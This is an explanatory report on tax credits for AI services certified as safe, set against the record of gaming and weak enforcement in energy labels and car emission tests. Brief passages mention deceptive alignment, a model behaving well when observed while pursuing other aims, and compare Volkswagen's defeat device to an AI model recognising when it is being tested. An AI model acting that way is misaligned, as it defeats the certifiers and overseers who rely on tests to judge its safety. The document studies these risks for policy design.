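# Can Certification-Linked Subsidies for Safe AI Products Survive Gaming and Label Inflation?

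## What is a certification-linked subsidy, and who has proposed one for AI?

A certification-linked subsidy is a payment, rebate or tax credit that a buyer or seller receives only if the product holds a given certificate or grade. Governments have used these subsidies mostly to save energy. For example, a household that buys a boiler or refrigerator with the right efficiency label gets part of the price back. Since 2025 a few legal scholars have argued that the US tax code should similarly reward people and firms that buy AI services certified as safe.

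Subsidies for efficient refrigerators work this way, though the numbers here are invented. A public body sets a standard that a refrigerator of a certain size may use at most 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A laboratory measures each model's electricity use under fixed conditions. If a model meets the standard, it is certified, and anyone who buys one can claim $100 from the government. Because the payment jumps at the 300 threshold, a model that uses 299 kilowatt-hours earns its buyer the same $100 as one that uses 150, while a model that uses 301 earns nothing. The subsidy therefore gives the maker of the 301 model a strong reason to save one kilowatt-hour, but gives the maker of the 299 model no reason to save any more.

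Many labels have several tiers, such as classes A to G on the EU energy label, and a government can pay a larger subsidy for higher tiers or subsidize only the top one. Schemes also differ in who certifies the product. Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and nobody checks before sale. ENERGY STAR, the US government's efficiency label, worked this way for many years. Under third-party certification, an independent body tests or reviews the product before it is sold.

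Suppose the maker of the 301 model wants the certificate. It can insulate the cabinet better or, if the laboratory keeps the door shut throughout the test, tune the machine to run well with the door shut but no better than before in a kitchen. Tuning the machine this way is gaming, which means raising the certified score without a matching rise in the quality the score is supposed to measure. Label inflation can undermine a certificate even when everyone is honest. If products improve and the thresholds stay the same, most models reach the top tier and buyers can no longer use the label to tell them apart.

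### The AI Safety Usage Credit

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, legal scholars at the University of Alabama, make the fullest case for bringing this instrument to AI in *Racing to Safety* (2026), an SMU Law Review article. They propose three tax measures: a credit for AI safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spends the money on public safety work. An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, had four parts, one of which was escalating tax penalties for non-compliance.

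A certification-linked subsidy is a financial incentive for consumers to choose certified products. Arbel (2026) proposes one for AI in *Catalytic Regulation*, an essay from April. His "AI Safety Usage Credit" would give a modest tax reduction to businesses and individuals who subscribe to AI services that meet a rigorous safety certification. He illustrates it with a 10% credit per token, the word or piece of a word by which AI companies bill for use. If two providers both charge $10 per million tokens and only one is certified, its customers pay $9 after the credit, while the other's pay $10.

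Arbel would certify properties that markets do not fully price. His examples are robustness to adversarial inputs (prompts crafted to make a model misbehave), resistance to deceptive alignment (when a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims), interpretability of a model's core reasoning (so that people can see how it reaches its answers), and safeguards against autonomous misuse. The 2025 draft proposed more conventional criteria. According to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed it, the credit would follow standards from bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, or ISO, its international counterpart. Those standards might cover robustness to attack, transparency in decision-making and resilience in high-stakes uses.

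None of these criteria can be measured as simply as a kilowatt-hour. Arbel admits that a comprehensive set may not exist yet, and proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them every six or twelve months as safety techniques improve, which is fast for a public standard. He does not say who would certify models, whether there would be one threshold or several tiers, or whether a model that qualified in January would lose its credit when the criteria tightened in July.

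He also expects the credit to have effects outside the United States. When the federal government gave tax advantages to efficient appliances, vehicles and building systems, he writes, Korean appliance makers, Japanese carmakers and Chinese solar-panel producers all redesigned their products to qualify, so a domestic certificate spread an American standard abroad without a treaty. A credit on AI services would likewise give Washington some leverage over developers it cannot regulate. The essay has no figures for how much of the foreign redesign came from the tax advantages. The analogy is also incomplete, because a tax credit applies to a purchase, and a company that downloads a foreign model's weights and runs them on its own machines pays the developer nothing per token. A 10% credit would give Washington little leverage over the developer in that case.

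Arbel discusses how developers might game the certificate mostly in his treatment of the research credit. He considers the most serious objection to research subsidies to be that real safety work is hard to tell from general capability work, and says that he and his co-author designed attestation and audit mechanisms to address this. He also argues that labs already have enough incentive to spend on capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially with their reputation at stake. He concedes that firms can in principle game tax credits, so he would add prizes that confer prestige, such as a presidential medal and a public safety leaderboard, which he thinks a lab cannot reliably fake.

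The argument from modest sums applies less well to the buyer's credit. For a provider with $5 billion a year in eligible sales, a 10% credit makes $500 million a year of its customers' money depend on certification. If its rivals are certified, the provider has to get certified too or cut its price. It can benefit just by passing the test, without diverting any funds. The leaderboard has the same problem, since places on it also depend on test scores.

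The draft's answers to safety-washing (safety work done for show) have a similar limit. By Narotzki's account, the draft acknowledges that no widely accepted safety metrics exist, that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI claims, and that companies may lobby for weaker standards or look for loopholes. It proposes starting with broad but verifiable categories of safety spending and refining them, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work in the meantime. That is sensible for a credit on spending, but it offers little help with certifying a product. Recapture, which takes tax benefits back from a company whose system later causes a serious safety failure, is stronger because it depends on actual events rather than a test. But it works only after the harm, and only when someone can trace the harm to the product. It is also awkward to apply to a buyer's credit,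 because the money went to the customers.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider reducing an AI tax for firms whose systems do well on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for safety, fairness or privacy. As with the credit, the money depends on a test result. They call the design fragile because, unless officials choose the thresholds carefully, keep updating them and watch for gaming, firms "may satisfy the formal test while changing little about underlying risk."

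### Why pay for safety instead of requiring it?

The economic case for a subsidy is that unsafe AI can harm people other than its buyers. A company that buys an AI service cares whether it gives customers bad advice, but has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger break into a hospital's network. Faivre and Cen argue that when a new model makes hacking easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions, not on the developer and its users. Economists call such an uncompensated cost an externality. Buyers will underpay for protection that mostly benefits other people, and a subsidy can make up some of the difference. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel see the result in the labs' budgets, estimating that labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe.

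AI providers can underinvest in safety even apart from any harm to outsiders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The AI model's errors can damage these firms' reputations or lead to fines, so a safer model is worth more to them. But because the firms bargain over the fee, the provider captures only part of that added value. It may therefore stop investing too early, even though the firms together would pay for more safety. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not the catastrophic risks that most concern Eyal-Cohen and Arbel.

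In Tsoy's model, a subsidy can also change who does the safety work without making the product safer. The safety of a firm's final product is k + n^ρ, where k is the firm's own safety work, n is the provider's, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how well the provider's general work carries over to the firm's particular use. Each firm raises the total to the level that pays for itself and then stops, so if the provider does more, the firm does less and the product is exactly as safe as before. A subsidy to the provider raises the total only once the provider has done so much that the firms have stopped doing safety work altogether. Until then, the subsidy has to go to the firms to have that effect. These subsidies lower the cost of safety work, not of purchases, so the result does not transfer directly to a buyer's credit.

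Fines and audits could also correct the shortfall. Tsoy finds that they raise safety at no cost to the treasury but cut profits and may slow adoption, whereas subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public funds. Arbel's reasons for preferring rewards are mainly political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race with China and calls for removing barriers to innovation, so he sees little appetite for mandates. A tax credit imposes no compliance costs, and senators can support it without arguing for restricting American companies. His other reason, which doesn't depend on the political climate, is that nobody yet knows enough to write good mandates. As he puts it, there is no seat belt for AI. Rewards could pay for research and testing that might inform later rules or a court's idea of reasonable care.

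The political argument looks weaker than it did when the draft appeared. Driessen (2026) notes in *Were Green Tax Credits Doomed From the Start?* that tax breaks have tended to persist, but that many of the green credits Congress enacted in 2022 were gone or curtailed by 2025, after one party passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The AI proposal is modeled on clean energy credits. A developer deciding whether to spend three years making a product certifiable would have to consider whether the credit will still exist by then.

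Arbel also says his measures have "little downside". However, in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a theoretical study of how the price of computing power affects safety, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) conclude that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. If that also holds for buyers' credits, a certificate that picks out the slightly safer product might be worse than no certificate.

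### Credits for safety research

Most of the lobbying for AI safety tax breaks has been for a different kind of subsidy. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for developers' spending on security research and responsible development in eight areas, including alignment and data privacy. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for handling risk as its models grow more capable. The credit would lapse after ten years. Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) that the group began lobbying Republicans that March to include the credit in their budget package.

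In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives an example for the same group. A developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying research gets 25% of the research amount, or $10 million. He treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the company $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate rate. A tax credit in the strict sense would reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million.

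Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also want a research credit, which Arbel models on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases, and he argues that it succeeded by redirecting money they already had. He points out that OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and delivered 1% to 2%.

A research credit pays developers for spending on safety work, whether or not the research makes any product safer, and the tax office has to check invoices to decide which spending counts. The usage credit pays for a result, so a developer that found a cheap way to make its model safe would profit as much as one that spent heavily. So would a developer that found a cheap way to pass certification without making its model safe. The research credit also requires spending to rise each year, to avoid paying for work that would have happened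 anyway. Arbel's sketch of the usage credit has no such rule, so a company that already buys from the certified provider would collect its 10% without changing anything.

### Has any government enacted one?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom appears to have enacted a buyer's credit for certified-safe AI. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* asks forecasters whether either country will, before 2029, reward companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit, which suggests that no such law was in force when the question was written. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of bills in Congress, showed only one enacted statute in mid-June, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. A bill before Congress,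 the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), does propose an AI tax credit, but for training staff. The evidence for other countries is thinner, and a small national or regional scheme may exist.

With no AI scheme to examine, the closest evidence is the record of energy and environmental labels. Two tests apply both to those labels and to AI. The first is whether the certificate still separates safer products from less safe ones once money depends on it. Gaming and label inflation are the two main ways to fail this test. The second is whether the subsidy still changes what firms build or what people buy. It does not if most of the money goes to inframarginal buyers, who would have bought the same product without it. A scheme can pass either test and fail the other. Failing only the second wastes money, but failing only the first could leave the public less safe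 than before, because the subsidy would move buyers toward products designed to pass the test rather than to be safe.

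## What went wrong when manufacturers certified themselves?

For its first 18 years, ENERGY STAR gave out its label largely on the manufacturer's word. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran the program together, and in most of its 60 or so product categories a company only had to report its own energy figures on a form. In June 2009, at the request of Senator Susan Collins, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, began testing whether a company could get the label by making the figures up.

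### Twenty products that did not exist

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturing firms, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone, and applied for all four to become Energy Star partners. The program accepted all four within two weeks. Nobody from the program phoned the firms or visited their addresses, and in two cases nobody looked at the website before accepting the firm. The new partners could download the label at once, although the program's rules required them to have a qualifying product first.

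The firms then applied for certification of 20 imaginary products, claiming energy figures that met the standards. The program certified 15, rejected two, and had not responded about the other three, including an "electric office hammer", when the investigation ended.

The program approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes and put a refrigerator on its public list within a day. The investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the list. An official emailed to ask whether the figure was right, and the dehumidifier got its label after they said it was. A gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator went through an automated system that called for human review only when a number looked odd. EPA officials said that the clock's energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. The program also certified an air cleaner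 whose picture showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater.

The program required independent confirmation for only four of the 20 products, and it rejected the two for which officials insisted on it. It rejected a ventilating fan after an official checked with the Home Ventilating Institute, which the investigators had named as the testing laboratory, and learned that the institute had never tested the fan. It also rejected a light bulb that lacked a certificate from a designated laboratory. The air cleaner needed a file number from Underwriters Laboratories to show that it met an ozone safety standard. The investigators left that box blank, and the program accepted their later email saying that the product complied. The fourth product, a string of decorative lights with test results from an invented laboratory, was among the three that got no answer.

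A lot of money depended on these approvals. The 2009 stimulus act provided nearly $300 million for state rebates on ENERGY STAR appliances, and federal agencies had to buy products with the label or a similar federal designation unless an exemption applied. Homeowners could also claim federal tax credits for many efficient products. A buyer of GAO's imaginary geothermal heat pump would have qualified for an uncapped credit of 30% of the cost, plus rebates in some states. According to GAO's follow-up audit, *Energy Star* (2011), states had paid 1.6 million rebates worth about $239 million by May 2011, or roughly $150 each. The label attracted customers even without a rebate. Real companies found one of the invented firms on the program's website and asked to place large recurring orders for its power adapters.

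### How many real products had false figures?

GAO's test showed what kinds of fraud could succeed, but not how many manufacturers were cheating. Officials at both agencies told investigators that tests of products already on sale and complaints from rival manufacturers kept companies honest, but GAO did not examine those controls.

The EPA's own auditors found that ENERGY STAR products had received very little checking. *ENERGY STAR Label Needs to Assure Superior Energy Conservation Performance* (2010), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, says the EPA tested no labelled products in the program's first ten years. In the 2006 fiscal year, the agency set aside $70,000 for such tests out of a product-labelling budget of $18.2 million. By the end of that year it had tested 160 models, when about 44,000 carried the label. It also could not give the auditors an example of one manufacturer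 reporting another. Later, after competitors complained about LG's test methods, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some of its refrigerators, and the dispute went to court.

Yet when the same auditors had real products tested for the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), 118 of 120 units met the standard. They ordered the labelled units online, two each of 60 models of monitors, printers and DVD and audio equipment, and a government laboratory tested them. The two that failed were the same model of printer. The auditors found no evidence that self-certification was letting in products that fell short.

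This result is weaker support for self-certification than it looks, because the standards were easy to meet. The auditors also tested 30 units without the label, and 18 of them met the standard. A manufacturer has little reason to lie about a requirement that its product already meets.

Household appliances did worse. In 2010, before third-party certification began, the Department of Energy started a pilot program to lab-test seven types of appliance that qualified for the stimulus rebates. It tested one unit of each model and, if that unit missed the standard by more than 5%, usually tested more units to rule out a fluke. The U.S. Department of Energy (2012) reported that 44 of the 239 models (18%) failed the first test and that it eventually referred 24 (10%) to the EPA for further action. The referral rate was 22% for freezers and 17% for room air conditioners, while none of the 19 water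 heaters was referred. Two refrigerators missed the standard by more than 150%.

The two sets of tests can't show whether rebates explain why 10% of appliances failed, compared with 2% of electronics. The products and standards differed, and a model can fail because of careless manufacturing as well as lying. Haier, for instance, traced the excess electricity use of four of its freezer models to a possible defect in a part.

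### Laboratories, certifiers and products off the shelf

EPA and DOE had already agreed in September 2009 to tighten the program, and GAO's findings sped up that work. Less than three weeks after GAO released the findings, *U.S. EPA, DOE Announce Changes to Bolster ENERGY STAR Program* (2010) ended automated approval. EPA staff would now review every application, manufacturers would have to submit full laboratory reports, and new partners could not use the label until EPA had approved one of their products.

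The larger change, which took effect on January 1, 2011, requires an EPA-recognised laboratory to test a product and a recognised certification body to review the results before the product can carry the label. The certification bodies also test models already on sale. They take units from shops and warehouses where possible, and the manufacturer may not choose which ones. Manufacturers pay for these tests, which gives the certifier a conflict of interest. If a model fails, the certifier has two days to tell the EPA, which can disqualify the model after hearing from the manufacturer.

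ENERGY STAR's current rules require certifiers to test at least 10% of models a year in most product categories and at least 5% in some others, such as computers and televisions. The EPA can nominate up to half of the models to be tested, and the certifier picks the rest at random.

The failure rate since the reform has been low but not negligible. The overall compliance rate was 93% in 2012, according to Contracting Business' *AHRI's EPA Energy Star Compliance Rate Reaches 97%* (2013). EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports a rate of 94% in 2023, with 1,218 models tested and 74 disqualified. Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74. All other products had 29 disqualifications against 1,086 tests, or a little under 3%. This figure is approximate because some models disqualified in 2023 had failed in an earlier year.

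These figures show that some products fail later checks even after passing a laboratory test before sale. They do not show that the reform made product claims more accurate, because nobody ran the same tests on the same categories before and after it. The 10% in the pilot came from appliances alone, while the 6% in 2023 covers everything from fryers to windows. If anything, 6% overstates the failure rate for the market as a whole, because the EPA can nominate models it has doubts about.

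Light bulbs were a persistent problem. From 2013, if a company's compact fluorescent bulbs came from a manufacturer with a poor record, the EPA made the company pay for extra tests of other bulbs from that manufacturer. ENERGY STAR says that the disqualification rate for these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", but gives no figure.

This testing made the label more expensive, and some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that they were thinking of taking part less. In a voluntary scheme, an honest firm may leave if the test costs more than the label is worth to it.

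### The EU still relies on declarations

The European Union kept self-certification. Under its energy label, manufacturers of everything except boilers declare their own results, and national authorities are supposed to catch false declarations after the products go on sale. Subsidies depend on these declarations too, because EU countries that subsidise labelled products must target the top efficiency classes that contain a significant number of models, or classes above those.

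The European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) gives the results of EEPLIANT 3, an EU-funded project in which 24 national authorities checked air conditioners, lighting, tumble driers, water heaters, space heaters and ventilators. They sent 265 products to laboratories, and 43% had problems with energy performance that went beyond the permitted measurement tolerance. Minor or major problems with the label display, the declaration of conformity or the technical documents were more common, affecting 82% of products in shops and 97% of those online.

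The authorities chose products they already suspected, so the 43% overstates the share of products in European shops with false labels if those suspicions were better than guesswork. Suppose a country's shops sell 1,000 models of lamp. Inspectors suspect 100 of them, and 40 of those are worse than their labels, as are 36 of the other 900. The true failure rate is 7.6%, but inspectors who test only suspect lamps will report about 40%.

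For the same reason, nobody can attribute the difference between Europe's 43% and ENERGY STAR's 6% to third-party certification. The Commission warns that the findings don't extend to other product groups or to the EU as a whole. A random sample would give a better answer at a moderate price. A laboratory test typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model, so testing 300 randomly chosen models would cost €300,000 to €3 million. If the true rate were around 8%, a sample of that size would estimate it to within about three percentage points.

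Testing enough products to deter cheating is a much bigger job. The EU's product database holds around two million models, and testing 1% of them in a laboratory would cost €20 million to €200 million. Between 2017 and 2024, the EU spent a little over €20 million to support national market surveillance and related work, although national authorities also have their own budgets.

The amount of checking varies widely by country. Some countries inspect 10 to 100 products a year, whereas Ireland inspected 24,000 in 2024 and Germany 73,000. Most of these inspections only involve looking at documents in shops and online. From 2017 to the end of 2025, the member states together recorded 3,147 in-depth checks, about 350 a year, and found violations in 57% of them, though these checks again concentrated on suspect products. Portugal and Romania reported no in-depth checks for 2023, and the Commission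 has begun legal proceedings against both. A manufacturer that sells mainly in a country with few checks can therefore declare a false figure at little risk, and the label looks the same there as in Germany.

### Which checks catch which failures

Invented products, false figures for real products and missing paperwork need different remedies. Reviewers can cheaply catch an invented product before sale by asking the named laboratory whether it tested the product. Market surveillance is almost useless against invented products, because inspectors buy products off the shelf and these are never there. Someone could still use an invented product's certificate to claim rebates on sales that never happened.

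Reviewers can also catch some missing paperwork before sale by refusing any application without a declaration or technical file. Inspectors have to check later whether shops and websites display the label properly. Such checks are cheap but reveal little about the product. A refrigerator with a missing document may still be efficient, and the Commission notes that only a laboratory test can establish whether it is.

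False figures are the most expensive to catch and matter most to a subsidy. An independent test before sale stops a manufacturer that never measured its product or lied about the result, but not one that submits an unusually good unit or later switches to a worse part. To catch those, someone has to buy the product as a customer would and test it again. Even that will miss a product that passes the test but performs worse in use.

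With an AI service, a provider could replace the certified model with a cheaper one overnight and keep the same name. The equivalent of buying off the shelf would be to test the service without warning through an ordinary customer account, and to keep testing for as long as the credit is paid. Delay is also a problem, because by the time the EPA disqualifies an appliance and the manufacturer has to stop using the label, buyers may have collected months of rebates on a product that should never have qualified.

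## How do firms respond when money depends on passing a test?

Manufacturers respond to a threshold even when nobody lies. If a payment jumps at a certain score, products cluster just past it, a pattern economists call bunching. In the invented example of a $100 subsidy for refrigerators that use at most 300 kilowatt-hours a year, suppose that each kilowatt-hour saved adds $4 to the cost of a refrigerator, and that buyers will pay more only if the refrigerator carries the subsidy. The maker of a 320-kilowatt-hour model redesigns it, because reaching 300 costs $80 and lets the maker raise the price by up to $100. The maker of a 330 model would have to spend $120, so it does nothing. Nobody spends another $4 to reach 299. Models that use between 300 and 325 disappear from the shops, and a cluster appears at exactly 300.

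### Stopping at the line

The US federal Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a new car's fuel economy falls. A carmaker owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon but $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. Fuel-economy labels create smaller steps because they round the rating to a whole number. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers manipulated their ratings precisely enough to land just on the favourable side of these steps. If carmakers had ignored the steps, ratings just above and just below them would have been about equally common.

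Most full-size refrigerator models on the US market from 2003 to 2011 also bunched at a standard, just meeting either the legal maximum for electricity use or the ENERGY STAR requirement. Few went beyond ENERGY STAR. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) found this by using federal and Californian records to calculate how far each model's electricity use fell below the legal maximum.

The cluster of models moved when the standard changed. The label required models to use 10% less electricity than the legal maximum before 2004, 15% less from 2004 and 20% less from April 2008. Manufacturers began selling models at the new level in the year the EPA announced it, and later dropped models that no longer qualified. Of the 2,752 models that one large retailer sold in 2008, 1,193 lost the label that April.

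The label was worth having even without a rebate. Houde estimates that it raised the price of certified refrigerators by 1% to 6%. Part of the evidence comes from 2010, when 21 models unexpectedly lost their labels after a rival reported faulty energy figures. Their manufacturers cut list prices by about 6%.

Bunching differs from gaming because a refrigerator that uses 20% less electricity than the law allows is a real improvement. However, Houde (2018) argues in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that a simple pass-or-fail label can crowd out higher-quality products. Houde also suggests, but does not test, that manufacturers may hold back better technology so that the regulator does not tighten the standard. A payment that rose gradually with the score would remove the reason to stop at the threshold.

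Clothes washers bunched less at the certification threshold than refrigerators did. Their standard combined energy and water use, and from 2007 many certified models performed better than it required. Houde guesses that manufacturers find it harder to meet a two-part standard exactly. An AI safety certificate with several criteria might also lead more products to exceed the threshold rather than just meet it, unless developers can tune for each criterion separately.

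### Good in the laboratory, worse on the road

Detecting gaming requires measurements of the product in ordinary use as well as its official score. The longest record of such measurements covers European cars.

In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which it phased in from 2012 to 2015. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car. Several countries also tied car taxes to emissions, and France began to subsidise cleaner models in 2008. All these policies relied on one laboratory test, in which a driver runs the car on rollers at a fixed series of speeds.

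*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares official fuel-consumption ratings with fuel-card records from the Netherlands, covering 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers. Models released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and 2014 models used almost 55% more. The official figure fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to under 4 in 2014, while actual use fell only from 6.5 in 2008 to 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the official improvement since the policies began was false.

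Carmakers could improve their test results in many ways. They could remove optional equipment from the test car to make it lighter, tape over its seams, take off the side mirrors and over-inflate the tyres. They could also calibrate the engine to run efficiently at the test speeds. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars. Carmakers also paid the independent laboratories that ran the tests, so independent testing, the main reform ENERGY STAR adopted in 2011, would not have been enough here.

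The fuel-card study has no comparison group, since the EU rule applied to every carmaker at once, and most of the drivers had company cars. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive. But the gap grew for every brand they examined, even after they allowed for changes in the mix of models, driving conditions and annual mileage. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found a similar pattern using data from a website where drivers log their own fuel use. Its *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2024) reports that official emissions of new combustion and hybrid cars fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre between 2009 and 2022, on a comparable basis, while real emissions fell from 172 to 162. By those figures, 18 of the 28 grams cut in official tests, or 64%, did not occur on the road.

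ICCT's *From laboratory to road international* (2017) compared several markets and found that the gap grew most in the EU and comparatively little in the United States. It attributes the smaller US growth to enforcement, under which officials retest cars from the production line and from the road and fine manufacturers that misstate fuel economy. The comparison cannot separate the effect of enforcement from that of other differences, such as how strict the targets were and how precisely US law specifies the test car.

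The EU replaced its fuel consumption test for cars in 2017. According to the European Commission, new cars have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021, and national authorities must check official values on cars already in use. *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (Steinmetz, Onverwagt and Bhoraskar, 2025) uses Dutch fuel-card data to estimate the gap between official and real-world consumption under the new test, at about 15% for petrol cars and 10% for diesels. The gap narrowed until 2022 and has widened since, although the rules did not change.

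Their explanation is that the EU set its targets for 2025 onwards partly as percentage cuts from each manufacturer's 2020 test results. A high 2020 figure would make a manufacturer's later target easier, so manufacturers had a reason to score badly until 2020 and the usual reason to score well afterwards. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) had warned of this in *Ending the cheating and collusion*, estimating that 10 extra grams per kilometre in the baseline would wipe out more than half of the rule's fuel savings up to 2025. A lower Dutch speed limit from March 2020 may explain part of the earlier narrowing. Still, any scheme that rewards improvement over a baseline gives firms a reason to make the baseline look bad.

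Plug-in hybrids show the widest gap between official ratings and real driving, even when nobody manipulates the test car. These cars can run on battery or petrol, so their official rating depends on an assumed share of electric driving. Grigolon, Park and Remy (2025) found that drivers covered 32% of their distance on electricity, while the older official formula assumed 67%. Governments subsidised these cars, by up to $7,500 each in the United States, even if buyers never plugged them in.

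In the Dutch data, plug-in hybrids' emissions were about 200% above the official value under the old test and about 350% above it under the new one. ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (2026) draws on the on-board meters of about 8 million cars of all kinds. For the plug-in hybrids, newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports five times more CO2 in real-world conditions. When money depends on a measure, the firms that benefit also have a reason to fight any improvement in it. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027, but a draft before the European Parliament in June 2026 would suspend future corrections. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* accuses the car industry of lobbying to scrap the corrections.

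### Software that detected the test

The most extreme case is Volkswagen, which the EPA accused in September 2015 of installing a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. This was software that used the steering, speed, running time and air pressure to infer whether a car was in a laboratory. It ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

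Buyers of the 2009 Jetta diesel, one of the affected models, could claim a $1,300 federal tax credit available only for cars certified to a strict emissions standard.

Testing cars from a showroom would have exposed a carmaker that taped up only its test car. Volkswagen would still have passed, because the cars it sold also had the software that recognized the laboratory test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring them while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Testing the released version of an AI model has the same limitation if the model can tell when it is being tested.

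### When is gaming cheaper than improving?

A firm that wants a certificate can improve its product or game the test. Let C be the cost of real improvement, G the cost of gaming, p the chance that someone detects the gaming, and F the penalty if they do, including any subsidy the firm must repay. Let S be the extra profit the certificate brings. The firm's expected gain is then:

- S − C if it improves the product
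- S − G − pF if it games the test
- zero if it stays out of the scheme

Since S appears in both of the first two lines, it drops out when the firm compares them. Gaming is the cheaper way to pass whenever

G + pF < C.

Suppose an appliance maker can spend $4 million to meet a standard honestly, or $0.5 million to tune its product to the test with a 5% chance of being caught. Gaming the test saves $3.5 million before any penalty, so honesty is cheaper only if the expected penalty exceeds that amount. Because the firm expects to pay the penalty only one time in 20, the penalty must exceed $70 million, which is 20 times the savings.

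Most penalties are far below that. A $20 million fine raises the expected cost of gaming to only $1.5 million, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 17.5% for honesty to cost less than gaming. Making the firm repay the subsidy deters gaming even less. If buyers have collected $10 million in rebates and the manufacturer's only penalty is to repay that amount, the expected cost of gaming is $0.5 million plus 5% of $10 million, or $1 million.

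A firm takes part only if the certificate's value, S, exceeds the lower of C, the cost of a better product, and G + pF, the expected cost of gaming. Suppose the certificate is worth $2 million, a better product costs $4 million, and gaming costs an expected $1.5 million, including the risk of a $20 million fine. The firm will game the test rather than improve its product. A small subsidy can therefore attract only firms that game. Arbel's argument that a modest subsidy is not worth gaming holds only where gaming costs more than the subsidy brings in. The same condition applies to an AI developer, with different figures.

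In this condition, p is the chance of detecting the gaming, which can be much lower than the chance of a retest. If ENERGY STAR's certifiers repeat the original test when they recheck a model, an appliance tuned to that test passes again, and p stays close to zero. F was also close to zero for European carmakers that taped up their test cars, because the rules did not clearly forbid taping. They had a reason to game whenever taping a car cost less than improving its engine.

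Large firms have more to gain from gaming. Reynaert and Sallee assume that a carmaker pays for gaming once, while real improvements add to the cost of every car. If a better refrigerator costs $20 more to make, real improvement costs (C) $4 million for a firm that sells 200,000 of them. A firm that sells 20,000 would spend $0.4 million on real improvement, less than the $0.5 million that gaming costs, so it has no reason to game. For a firm that sells a million, C is $20 million and the penalty must exceed $390 million to deter gaming, so penalties have to grow with sales.

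Competition adds to the pressure to game the test. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market, a carmaker that games while all its rivals are honest raises its profit by 20% without an emissions rule and by 38% with one. A carmaker that stays honest while all its rivals game loses 10% without the rule and 16% with it. Widespread gaming may also make enforcement harder. American regulators forced Volkswagen's cars off the market quickly. Reynaert and Sallee doubt the regulators could have done so if most new cars had had the same fault, and suspect that European carmakers felt protected by one another's gaming.

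Firms can combine real improvement with gaming, although the condition treats the two as alternatives. The first improvements to a product are often cheap, so a firm may make those and then game the test to reach the threshold. This fits the European record, in which about a third of the official improvement was real.

### Is some gaming tolerable?

If a third of the improvement is real, a government pays almost three times as much for each unit of real improvement as for each unit reported. It might accept that, since the price could still be good. Houde (2013), in *Bunching with the Stars*, an early draft of the refrigerator study, concludes that ENERGY STAR performs surprisingly well on economic efficiency even though firms respond to it strategically.

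Buyers can gain from gaming too. Reynaert and Sallee simulate an EU-style rule that cuts the average fuel rating by 5%, which carmakers meet entirely by gaming. Buyers who believe the false ratings lose €17 per household by choosing the wrong cars. But they gain €232 from lower prices, because carmakers pass on part of what they save by gaming. Overall, they are €215 better off than if carmakers had complied honestly. Without any rule, the same gaming leaves buyers €24 worse off.

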